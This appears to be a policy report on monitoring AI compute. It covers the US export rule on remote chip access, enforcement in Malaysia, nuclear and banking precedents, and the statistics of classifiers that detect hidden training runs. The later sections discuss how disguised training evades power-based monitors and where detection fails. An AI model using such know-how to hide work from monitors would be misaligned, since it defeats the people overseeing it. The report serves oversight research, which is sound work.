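The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips through the cloud. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industry groups and foreign governments have resisted the new one. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when BIS issued its own rule.

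### The 12 million TPP limit

The licence requirement applies when a data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. This is BIS's standard measure of a chip's computing power:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length.

The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. A chip can usually do twice as many operations a second on numbers half as long, so multiplying by bit length stops it from looking faster merely because it uses shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. The limit is therefore

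12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

TechCrunch reached the same figure, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit is around 300 chips for newer B200s, which have about 2.5 times the computing power.

At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s running for a year perform

750 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is just short of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and less than a tenth of the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶. Reaching 10²⁶ would take these chips more than ten years. Even the slow, 18-month run that Seferis and Fist consider needs seven times as many chips.

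WilmerHale calls the limit notably low and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. A low limit helps a monitor by leaving a margin for customers who rent from several places and for models that need less compute each year. But it also covers a lot of ordinary business, since a popular chatbot can easily need more than 750 chips. A cluster of that size draws less than a megawatt, so satellites are unlikely to find it and the rule has to rely on paperwork.

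US policy on direct sales, by contrast, has loosened. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider, case by case, licences to export to China chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, if the exporter meets certain conditions. A Chinese company may therefore be able to buy some chips directly that it would need special permission to use in Malaysia.

### Counting across customers and sites

According to WilmerHale, the limit applies to a data centre's restricted customers combined. Suppose a data centre in Thailand rents 400 H100s to a Chinese retailer and 500 to a Singapore start-up whose parent company is in Beijing. Neither customer is over the limit alone, but their combined access to 14.4 million TPP exceeds it.

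Data centres also have to be counted together if they are "linked", meaning a network lets them share work as a single pool. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider keeping their Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's.

The rule does not require anyone to add up what one customer rents from unrelated operators. Those sites might count as linked if the customer ran a single job across them, but no operator could see that from its own records. Seferis and Fist's proposal for detecting divided training runs depends on pooling this information, which the rule does not provide for.

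### What a supplier has to find out

A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go to a data centre over the limit. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. A supplier might seem better off not asking, which the rule addresses in three steps.

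1. The supplier must obtain information about the checks that the data centre makes on its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them.
2. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. Otherwise the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.
3. If the answers are satisfactory and no licence is necessary, the supplier must still warn the buyer that a later change of use may require one.

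The presumption is the most useful part of the rule for detection, because BIS doesn't have to prove who was using the chips if it can show that a supplier shipped them to a data centre that would not answer. This comes close to a suggestion by Baker and colleagues that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

The checks cover more than the customer's registered address. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule's wording covers control as well as ownership, so a company might count if a minority Chinese shareholder makes its decisions. The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A data centre therefore has to ask about its customers' customers, who may have no contract with it and no reason to answer its questions.

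The obligations continue after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips to serve European customers and later rents them to Chinese customers above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. This applies to foreign operators, including those that had no part in the original purchase, and to data centres that American companies run abroad.

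The rule appears to leave out data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them are not exported. A Chinese company renting computing power in Johor, Malaysia, therefore now faces a stricter rule than one renting it in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have covered data centres in the United States.

### Monthly reports and the 90-day deadline

BIS also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Shipments to American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. According to the National Law Review (2026), each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

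These reports will give BIS a regular record of who received which chips in five important countries, but they would not show whether a chip left the building six months later. Elsewhere, a supplier that concludes it doesn't need a licence keeps its customer checks on file and sends BIS no monthly reports.

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule does not define "significant", though 12 million TPP is a reasonable guess. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. An operator that ignores the deadline may not have broken any identifiable rule, but it would have trouble buying its next generation of chips.

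That threat is probably more effective against a foreign data centre than a fine would be, because the United States can stop the operator from getting new chips even though it cannot shut down those already installed. BIS can also send a company a letter stating that particular shipments need a licence, which lets the agency act on intelligence the supplier has not seen.

Suppliers within reach of American courts also face criminal and civil penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a deliberate violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and a civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. For a sale of 750 H100s at $30,000 each, the maximum civil fine would be $45 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation of New York's AI law.

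### What the records can prove

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's ownership documents | The owners and parent company that the customer declared | Whether somebody else is in control |
| Rental contract and bills | How many chips the customer could use, and for how long | Whether the chips ran, and what they computed |
| Supplier's monthly report | Which chips went to which company | Where the chips are now |
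| Report claiming an exemption | The purpose that the customer declared | Whether the chips did anything else |

None of these records identifies a training run. A data centre needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, whether the company trains a model, answers customers' questions or leaves the chips idle. BIS can therefore prove a breach from a contract, an ownership chart and a missing licence, without having to classify the workload, which is the hardest technical problem in monitoring compute.

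However, the rule is a poor guide to what people are doing with AI. An American or Saudi company could train a model of 10²⁷ FLOP in a Malaysian data centre without triggering the limit on remote access. BIS would hear about a Chinese company's 1,000 chips, even though those chips could complete only about an eighth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a year.

One exemption does depend on what the computing is used for. A data centre needs no licence if it provides Chinese companies with computing only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The system must do nothing else, and it must not generate text, images, audio, video or software. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS, but the law firms' summaries mention no technical check on what the chips do. The classifiers that researchers tested in 2026 would be little help,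 because training a recommender system involves a backward pass, as training a language model does, and correctly detecting "training" would not distinguish the two.

Ownership is the weaker of the two kinds of evidence, because a customer can falsify its identity more easily than its bills. A data centre that checks its customers honestly may still be fooled by a convincing front company, and one that earns most of its income from Chinese customers has a reason not to check carefully. The presumption penalises a failure to answer, but it doesn't help with a false answer that looks complete.

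### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS (2026) says that the rule's purpose is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". It makes little sense to stop a Chinese company from buying 10,000 chips because it might train a dangerous model on them, but let it rent the same chips across the border. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the rule's text, the restrictions will make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models.

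WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule. The 2018 Act concerns exports of goods, software and technology, and BIS had long said that computing services were none of these. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law to regulate remote access.

BIS can answer that the rule formally restricts the supply of chips for a particular use, as export controls have always done. US export regulations also already define a transfer to include a change of use. This argument looks strong for new shipments but is weaker for chips that a foreign company bought lawfully years ago, where the only new event is a rental contract.

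BIS also claims some of these rentals were illegal all along. The 2023 restriction covered exports "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says this phrase always included chips in a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power, and that companies in breach should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". A company that relied on the earlier guidance would have a decent defence and a strong reason not to volunteer its records.

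Some suppliers may have anticipated the rule. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the Financial Times reported before BIS issued it that Nvidia had told cloud partners to keep Chinese customers to 49% of new business. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could have followed that advice and still be more than six times over the new limit.

BIS used a procedure that let the rule take effect before the public could comment, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. Unusually, it also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it. This matters for enforcement because BIS now has to run a demanding licensing scheme that it has publicly attributed to other parts of government.

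### Malaysia's chip and power records

US investigators cannot freely enter data centres in other countries, so the rule depends partly on what host governments know and will share. By November 2026, Malaysia had approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 were operating. On 12 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that a new law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them.

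Comparing chip imports with electricity use could expose large discrepancies. Suppose a site declares 10,000 B200s. At 1.9 kilowatts per chip and the usual 60 to 80% of full load, it should draw between 11.4 and 15.2 megawatts on average. If half the chips have left the country, the range falls to between 5.7 and 7.6 megawatts, which an inspector would notice. If only 1,000 have left, the range is 10.3 to 13.7 megawatts, which mostly overlaps with the normal range, even though 1,000 chips is more than three times the US limit.

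Even a large gap could have an innocent explanation, because the chips may be in the building but switched off. Malaysia also plans to charge data centres for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use, which would make this explanation more expensive to give. An inspection would show whether the chips are there. According to The Vanguard USA, Tom's Hardware noted that the minister had not said whether there would be inspections or whether operators would have to disclose chip models and serial numbers.

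### Location checks on the chips

A chip could also help show where it is. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a question and measures how long the answer takes. The chip signs its answer with a secret key so that no other machine can reply in its place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer that reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the question being sent came from at most 1,000 kilometres away, about half the distance to the nearest part of China. A slow answer proves much less, since the network may just have been busy.

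The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user. This reporting duty matters as much as the technology, because without it a company could discover that its chips were missing and not report it.

Location checks would help against smuggling but not against remote access, because a check on a chip in Johor gives the same result whether the person renting it is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai.

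### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, faces allegations involving both smuggling and remote access. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made chip deals worth $12 billion, and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, is also alleged to have channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Megaspeed has said it takes its US export control obligations "extremely seriously".

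If the $12 billion figure is right, the scale was easy to see. Even at $60,000 a chip, $12 billion would buy 200,000 chips, hundreds of times the number that now triggers the licence requirement. Nvidia presumably knew what it had sold and to whom. The dispute is about where the chips went and who used them, and settling it would require the power to inspect sites and demand customer records.

On the day he announced the disclosure law, Johari said Malaysia's government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. He added that the US authorities could always ask his government to confirm what they needed to know. The US government had reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a special entity list, according to TechCrunch's account in The Vanguard USA.

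The new rule gives Washington more leverage over both. A supplier must now ask Speedmatrix about its customers before shipping it more chips, and needs a licence if it gets no proper answer. Malaysia is one of the five countries where most shipments need a licence anyway, and BIS will consider how well each country cooperates on enforcement when it decides on applications. The Commerce Department has also said it could respond with import restrictions if a country tolerates evasion. Malaysia therefore has a reason to investigate that it did not have when its minister declined to do so.

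## Historical comparison: detection systems that could not enforce

The Bureau of Industry and Security can withhold new chips from a data centre whose operator won't answer questions. Most other monitors of AI have no such power. An analyst with a satellite image can only publish it, and no AI law of 2026 requires anyone to act on a cloud company's suspicions. Monitors in arms control and banking have worked under similar limits for decades.

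### Four ways detection could matter

A government or company might comply with a rule because it expects a violation to be detected. If exposed, it can lose allies, customers or investors even if no court hears the case. This threat deters only governments and companies that care about those losses and think detection is likely.

Detection can also reassure rivals. Suppose two states would both prefer that neither train a certain kind of model, but each would train one if it thought the other was. Each needs good evidence that the other is holding back, but neither has to punish the other. A monitoring system may therefore be most useful in the years when it finds no such training.

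Third parties may have powers that the detector lacks. A supplier can refuse to sell, a bank can refuse to lend, and a parliament can call witnesses. In Memphis, xAI began removing its extra gas turbines after the public complained, although the people who photographed the turbines had no power to order their removal.

Evidence that nobody can act on when it is found may support a prosecution later, if somebody preserves it. Criminal law rarely applies retroactively, so preserved evidence helps mostly when the act was already illegal and the authorities were slow, or when a later rule depends on a record of what was normal before it.

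### The case against detection alone

Iklé's 1961 article, which Roberts quotes at length, gave several reasons why the consequences of detection might be too weak to deter anyone. Iklé had little faith in world opinion because people forget quickly. He expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He thought the injured country might decide that its other dealings with the violator mattered more than responding to the violation.

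He distinguished responses that restore the earlier balance from responses that punish. Restoration deters poorly, because a cheat who is caught ends up no worse off than before. Suppose that cheating is worth 100 to a state if nobody notices, and that monitors catch it 80% of the time. If being caught only cancels the gain, the expected value of cheating is

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20.

Cheating still has an expected value of 20, so it is worthwhile unless the cheating itself costs more than that. A penalty above 25, on top of the lost gain, would make the expected value negative. Better detection reduces the penalty needed, to just over 5 at a 95% detection rate. But with no penalty and no cost of cheating, the expected value stays positive at any detection rate below 100%.

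Detecting violations without punishing them may also encourage more violations. Before anyone has been exposed, potential violators have to guess how much exposure would harm them. If the first exposure has no consequences, the others learn that they have little to fear. The Chinese laboratories that Anthropic named in February 2026 appeared again in its September report, which is consistent with this argument, though they may never have feared exposure.

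Another objection is that monitoring could harm the people observed, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. They suggest requiring several parties to approve the use of any monitoring device that could also shut chips down. The objection still applies when the monitor cannot enforce anything, because whoever holds the information can use it for other purposes.

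### North Korea's nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that nine of them have not, including the United States, China and North Korea. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs a monitoring network anyway. Its stations detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive material.

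The CTBTO's monitoring network detected all six tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017. The network was about 60% complete at the time of the first test, but 22 seismic stations recorded the explosion and placed it within an area of 880 square kilometres, according to the Arms Control Association. Two weeks later, a station 7,500 kilometres away in Canada found traces of xenon-133, a radioactive gas, which confirmed that the explosion was nuclear. CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* reports that more than 60 seismic stations recorded the second test and more than 100 monitoring facilities recorded the last.

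Under the treaty, a member could request an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres, and the inspected country could not refuse. These inspections are unavailable until the treaty takes effect (CTBTO, *On-site inspection*). North Korea is one of the 44 countries that must ratify the treaty first, so by not ratifying, it helps block inspections of its own territory.

Only governments could act on the detections. The UN Security Council condemned North Korea's 2006 test as a clear threat to international peace and imposed sanctions within a week, before the xenon result arrived, but North Korea tested five more times.

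This weakens the case for deterrence less than it seems to, because North Korea was not hiding. It announced the first test six days in advance, and a state that wants others to fear its bomb gains from being detected. The network confirmed the claim with data that did not come from a rival's intelligence service. That matters because, as Roberts describes, many American allies had come to doubt US evidence of violations, and some found it easier to argue about the evidence than to join in penalties.

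Supporters of the network can point to a large fall in nuclear testing, but the network can't have caused most of it. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk closed in 1991, long before most of the stations were running. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports more than 2,000 tests before the treaty opened for signature in 1996, and fewer than a dozen since, six of them North Korean. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told reporters that if a state tested a weapon, "it will be known to all".

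The network may do more to keep testing from resuming. In late 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests and said he had ordered American tests "on an equal basis". A Russian deputy foreign minister replied that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did first. A conditional promise like this is much easier to keep when each side can see whether the other has tested.

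### The seismic events of June 2020

The network provides less reassurance about small explosions. It can identify tests with yields of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. On 6 February 2026, a senior US official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.

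In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later, Floyd (2026) disclosed in a further statement that there had been two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, and said that the data were not sufficient to establish their cause. The two statements are compatible, but a suspicious reader could take the second as a retreat from the first.

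NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also examined the records. It found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. China called the accusation a pretext for new American tests, and the detector had no means of settling the dispute.

An inspection might once have settled the accusation, but it is probably too late now, because the accusation came more than five years after the event. Aftershocks become rarer every day after an explosion, and some of the most useful radioactive traces decay quickly, which is why the treaty would have inspectors at the border within six days of a request. Stored readings can still be used once a treaty takes effect, but they can't replace evidence that nobody had the right to collect at the time.

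### North Korea's plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had more access in North Korea than the CTBTO has anywhere. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until April 1992. That May it declared less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said it had chemically extracted from used reactor fuel in a single round of reprocessing.

By July the inspectors had found that their plutonium and waste samples matched neither each other nor the declared history of the fuel. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, writes that the analyses revealed several rounds of reprocessing. They did not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Waste stores might have held evidence of the amount, and American satellite images showed two likely ones, which North Korea had tried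 to disguise by planting trees.

On 9 February 1993, the IAEA asked for access to both sites under its power to make "special inspections". North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the request relied on another country's information. In March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, about nine months after the first inconsistencies, the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council.

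According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the board found that North Korea had denied access and that the agency therefore could not rule out a diversion of plutonium to weapons. The board did not find that a diversion had occurred. The measurement was uncertain, but the agency could prove that North Korea had committed a breach by refusing access.

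The Security Council had the power to impose sanctions on North Korea, but in May 1993 it voted only to "invite" the country to comply, 13 to 0 with China and Pakistan abstaining. Fischer considers this hesitation perhaps even more serious than the IAEA's difficulties, because the Council's members had promised in 1992 to take appropriate measures against any violation the agency reported. A year after the vote, North Korea unloaded its reactor so hastily that the inspectors could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history.

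The United States then proposed sanctions, and North Korea repeated its warning that sanctions would mean war. A visit by former President Jimmy Carter eased the crisis and led to the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its reactors and reprocessing plant. In return it would receive two modern power reactors, at a cost of about $4 billion, along with fuel oil and steps towards diplomatic relations. The IAEA would have to wait at least five years to inspect the waste stores.

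Critics complained that North Korea was being paid to stop something it should never have started, and that other states would copy it. The objection is fair, and rewarding a violation sets a worse example than leaving it unpunished. But one of the frozen reactors, due for completion in 1995, could have made enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year, or 35 to 70 from 1996 through 2002. The true figure may be much lower, because this estimate assumes North Korea would have finished the reactor on time and run it well.

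The IAEA's detection work helped bring about the freeze because another party supplied both the threat and the reward. Robert Gallucci, the chief US negotiator, credited sanctions with an important role, and American concessions clearly mattered too. But if the inspectors had accepted the declaration, the United States would have had a much weaker case for demanding anything. The agency also kept inspectors at the site to check that the freeze held.

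The arrangement ended in December 2002, when North Korea cut the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. After 17 rounds of technical talks, the agency had not verified the original declaration, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb less than four years after the inspectors were expelled.

Other countries' willingness to help depended on whether they felt threatened. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and that East Asian states cared equally little about Iraq's. An AI developer's rivals might respond more strongly than distant governments, but they would have more reason to exaggerate.

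### Banks' suspicious-activity reports

Banks send their findings to authorities with the power to investigate and prosecute. American banks must tell the Treasury about transactions that look like money laundering or other crimes, and they must not tell the customer that they have done so. They file millions of reports, and the authorities use a limited share of them.

Part of the reason is that investigators have limited time. If an agency received a million reports a year and each took two hours to assess, it would need more than 1,100 staff, each working 1,800 hours a year, just to assess them. Banks also have little reason to be selective, because they can be fined heavily for missing a criminal, while an unnecessary report means some paperwork.

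However, "use" is hard to define, because a report that nobody reads when it arrives can become valuable years later, when police already have a suspect and need to find the accounts. Of the three precedents, this one best supports storing evidence for later, because the conduct was already illegal and the authorities already had their powers. The bank's own actions have less effect. It creates a record and may close the account, but the customer can then try another bank.

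The reports also support the objection about power. Many describe people who have committed no crime and can't correct a report they don't know exists. A similar system for AI would probably work better for large training runs than for model access. Few customers rent tens of thousands of chips, so a regulator could investigate each one. Developers have far more accounts to search, and a duty to report every suspicious one could easily produce more reports than anyone could read.

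### Responding to an uncertain signal

Most of the findings discussed so far were suspicions that still needed resolving. Baker and colleagues set out five responses to inconclusive evidence, from least to most severe. The table compares them with their nearest equivalents in the North Korean case and applies them to the earlier accounting example, in which 75 million chip-hours on a cluster of 100,000 H100s had no explanation.

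| Response | North Korea, 1992–94 | Unexplained chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | The IAEA requested records and explanations | Ask how efficiently the declared jobs used the chips |
| Investigate the suspicious area | Inspectors took more samples and briefly visited two sites | Re-run more of the declared work and interview the engineers |
| Use more intrusive methods | The IAEA demanded a special inspection, which North Korea refused | Let inspectors read the operator's code |
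| Pause the activity | No pause until the freeze of October 1994 | Switch off the cluster during the investigation |
| Impose a partial penalty | The IAEA suspended technical assistance | Impose a smaller fine than for a proven breach |

Clarification should usually come first, because many anomalies have ordinary explanations. In the accounting example, inefficient engineering could explain the whole gap. Baker and colleagues cite arms-control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts from both sides to handle such questions promptly. A commission would also have been a better place than a public speech to raise the seismic events of 2020.

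A focused investigation takes up the operator's time as well as the inspector's, which gives honest operators a reason to keep good records. More intrusive checks can expose the operator's secrets, because each additional detail that inspectors request increases the risk of a leak.

Pausing 100,000 chips for two weeks would also cost about $67 million at $2 per chip-hour. That may be reasonable if a dangerous run could otherwise finish in that time, but a rival with a say in the decision could use false alarms to slow a competitor. Switching off the known cluster also doesn't stop work on a hidden one.

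Partial penalties can deter a party that commits many ambiguous violations and counts on nobody proving any of them. Suppose a breach is worth $50 million and the full fine is $500 million. A fine of $100 million, a fifth of the full amount, would make each ambiguous breach unprofitable. But an honest operator with an unexplained gap would pay the same fine, so the penalty is hard to defend unless the operator has had a real chance to explain.

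In North Korea the sequence broke down at the third response. The IAEA could ask questions and take samples while the government cooperated, but no one had decided what would happen if it refused. An AI agreement that left this undecided would risk the same delay.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

North Korea could not stop the shock waves from its nuclear tests from crossing the border, but a training run sends out no signal that identifies it from a distance. AI inspectors would therefore usually need access that the suspect can refuse, as the IAEA does.

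A nuclear explosion is also easier to define than a forbidden training run. The negotiators of the test-ban treaty understood it to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, whether for weapons or for peaceful purposes. No comparable physical event separates a lawful training run from an unlawful one. Roberts saw a similar problem with biological weapons, where the line between permitted and prohibited work is "murky" compared with the line between testing and not testing.

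Computing has far more lawful uses than plutonium, many of them unrelated to AI. Baker and colleagues suggest moving non-AI work to other types of chip or developing separate checks for it, but either would burden people who are not under suspicion. In this respect, monitoring compute is more like monitoring bank payments than monitoring nuclear tests.

A slow response is much less useful for software, because software is easy to copy. The Agreed Framework could freeze North Korea's programme two years after the first discrepancies because the reactors were still at known sites. A developer could copy a trained model's parameters to another country long before two governments could negotiate an agreement. Even in the nine months that the IAEA took to refer the case to the Security Council, 10,000 H100s could nearly complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

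Monitors of AI have an advantage over those who monitored North Korea's nuclear programme, because AI developers depend on outside suppliers. North Korea built its own reactors, so no foreign supplier could stop the programme by withholding parts. Almost nobody can make advanced AI chips without TSMC and its suppliers, and developers have to keep buying new chips to stay at the frontier. A government that learns of a violation too late to prevent it may therefore still be able to make further violations harder by restricting the developer's supply of chips.

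## How to judge a detection system for governance

A government that restricts a developer's supply of chips because of an alarm needs to know how often such alarms are right. That depends on how rare violations are as well as on the detector's accuracy. Even a detector whose alarms are nearly always right achieves little if it covers few of the relevant chips, or if nobody acts on what it finds.

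### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a cloud company is running 10,000 jobs that its customers describe as inference or non-AI work, and 10 of them are really training. The company uses a classifier with the laboratory error rates from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Assume that these rates, which apply to 30-second windows, also hold for whole jobs. The company then gets

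0.989 × 10 ≈ 10 true alarms and

0.0306 × 9,990 ≈ 306 false alarms.

Only about 3% of the alarms are right.

The same classifier did far better in the laboratory, where 97.4% of its alarms were right. Rahman and Tajdari had deliberately collected a lot of training, so it supplied more than half of the readings, compared with one job in a thousand here. The share of alarms that are right is called precision. If r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and p the share of jobs that are really training, then

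precision = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p)).

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, one-thirtieth of the laboratory rate, for half of the company's alarms to be right. Raising recall to 100% would leave precision at about 3%.

Whether 3% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If somebody spends an hour comparing each flagged job with the customer's bill and stated purpose, checking all 316 alarms takes one person about eight weeks, which is reasonable for finding 10 hidden training runs. If each alarm automatically suspends a 100-chip job for a day, the false alarms waste about $1.5 million of innocent customers' computing time at $2 per chip-hour.

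### Getting fewer false alarms

The simplest change is to require a higher probability before raising an alarm. The classifier gives each window a probability of being training, and its user sets the threshold for an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to set the threshold low, and a cloud company to set it high to spare its customers false alarms. Suppose a higher threshold cut the false-positive rate to 0.1% and the recall to 80%. The company would get 8 true alarms and 10 false ones, missing two more real cases but avoiding 296 false alarms.

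A second check can preserve more of the real cases. If another test confirms 95% of the true alarms and wrongly confirms 3% of the false ones, about 9 true alarms and 9 false ones remain. But this only works if the two tests make different mistakes. Any classifier that relies on power draw will probably misclassify a scientific simulation whose power draw resembles training, whereas a conversation with the customer's engineers might establish what the workload is.

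The company could also use billing records to exclude jobs that are too small to matter. If only 200 of the 10,000 jobs use enough chips for a reportable run, and all 10 hidden ones are among them, the original classifier would give 10 true alarms and 6 false ones. Its precision would rise from 3% to about 63%.

Repeated measurement helps if the errors vary from one moment to the next. Suppose the company flags a job only if at least three of five windows look like training. If the errors are independent, the false-positive rate would fall from 3.06% to about 0.03%, or three false alarms in 10,000 jobs. But if the errors come from a few unusual programs that resemble training all day, five windows will produce the same 306 false alarms as one. Real programs probably fall between these two cases.

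In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested repeated measurement on simulated readings from a meter on a data centre's power supply. Training makes the power rise and fall about once a second, as chips alternate between computing and exchanging data, and their method tracks this rhythm as it drifts. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per run.

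That is a large improvement, but smaller than it would be if the errors were independent. A day contains 288 five-minute observations, and if each had a separate 27% chance of detecting a run, almost no run would have gone undetected. The misses therefore probably cluster in runs that are hard to detect throughout. The simulation also leaves out much of what happens in a real facility, and other work with a similar rhythm triggers the same alarm.

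In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that a real H200 chip draws during its declared work, then flagged anything that looked different. His monitor raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows look different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

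At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be much lower or higher, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson calculates that the results on inference are compatible with anything from zero to about six false alarms an hour.

### From an alarm to a decision

Even a correct alarm has to pass through several steps before it changes anything. The probabilities in the following table are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones, and each assumes that the previous steps succeeded.

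| Step | Assumed probability | Hidden runs remaining, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the run uses monitored chips | 0.7 | 70 |
| Detection: the monitor flags it | 0.9 | 63 |
| Attribution: somebody establishes who is responsible | 0.8 | 50 |
| Report: the finding reaches an authority | 0.5 | 25 |
| Action: the authority does something about it | 0.5 | 13 |

The overall probability of action is

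0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.6%.

Improving detection from 0.9 to 0.99 would remove nine-tenths of the classifier's misses but raise the overall figure only to 13.9%. Raising the probability of action from 0.5 to 0.9 instead would bring it to 22.7%. If the probability of reporting also rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the overall figure would reach about 41%.

The ranking depends on the inputs. If the monitors covered only a tenth of the relevant chips, wider coverage would help most. The calculation also ignores how hard each improvement would be to make. Passing a law that requires cloud companies to report might be harder than improving a classifier, or much easier.

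The steps can also affect each other. Suppose the regulator raises detection to 0.99 by lowering the alarm threshold. If the extra false alarms make its staff less willing to act, and the probability of action falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the overall figure is 11.1%, lower than before the change. A weak response to a true alarm is a realistic worry, because OpenAI's staff had an early warning in June 2026 and advised that the test could continue.

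### Coverage and unfamiliar cases

Nuclear inspectors also had to decide how good their monitoring should be. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how an advisory group gave the IAEA figures for four goals in 1977: the quantity of material that matters, the time allowed for detecting its loss, the probability of detecting it and the probability of a false alarm. The group offered the figures, and the agency accepted them, as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections.

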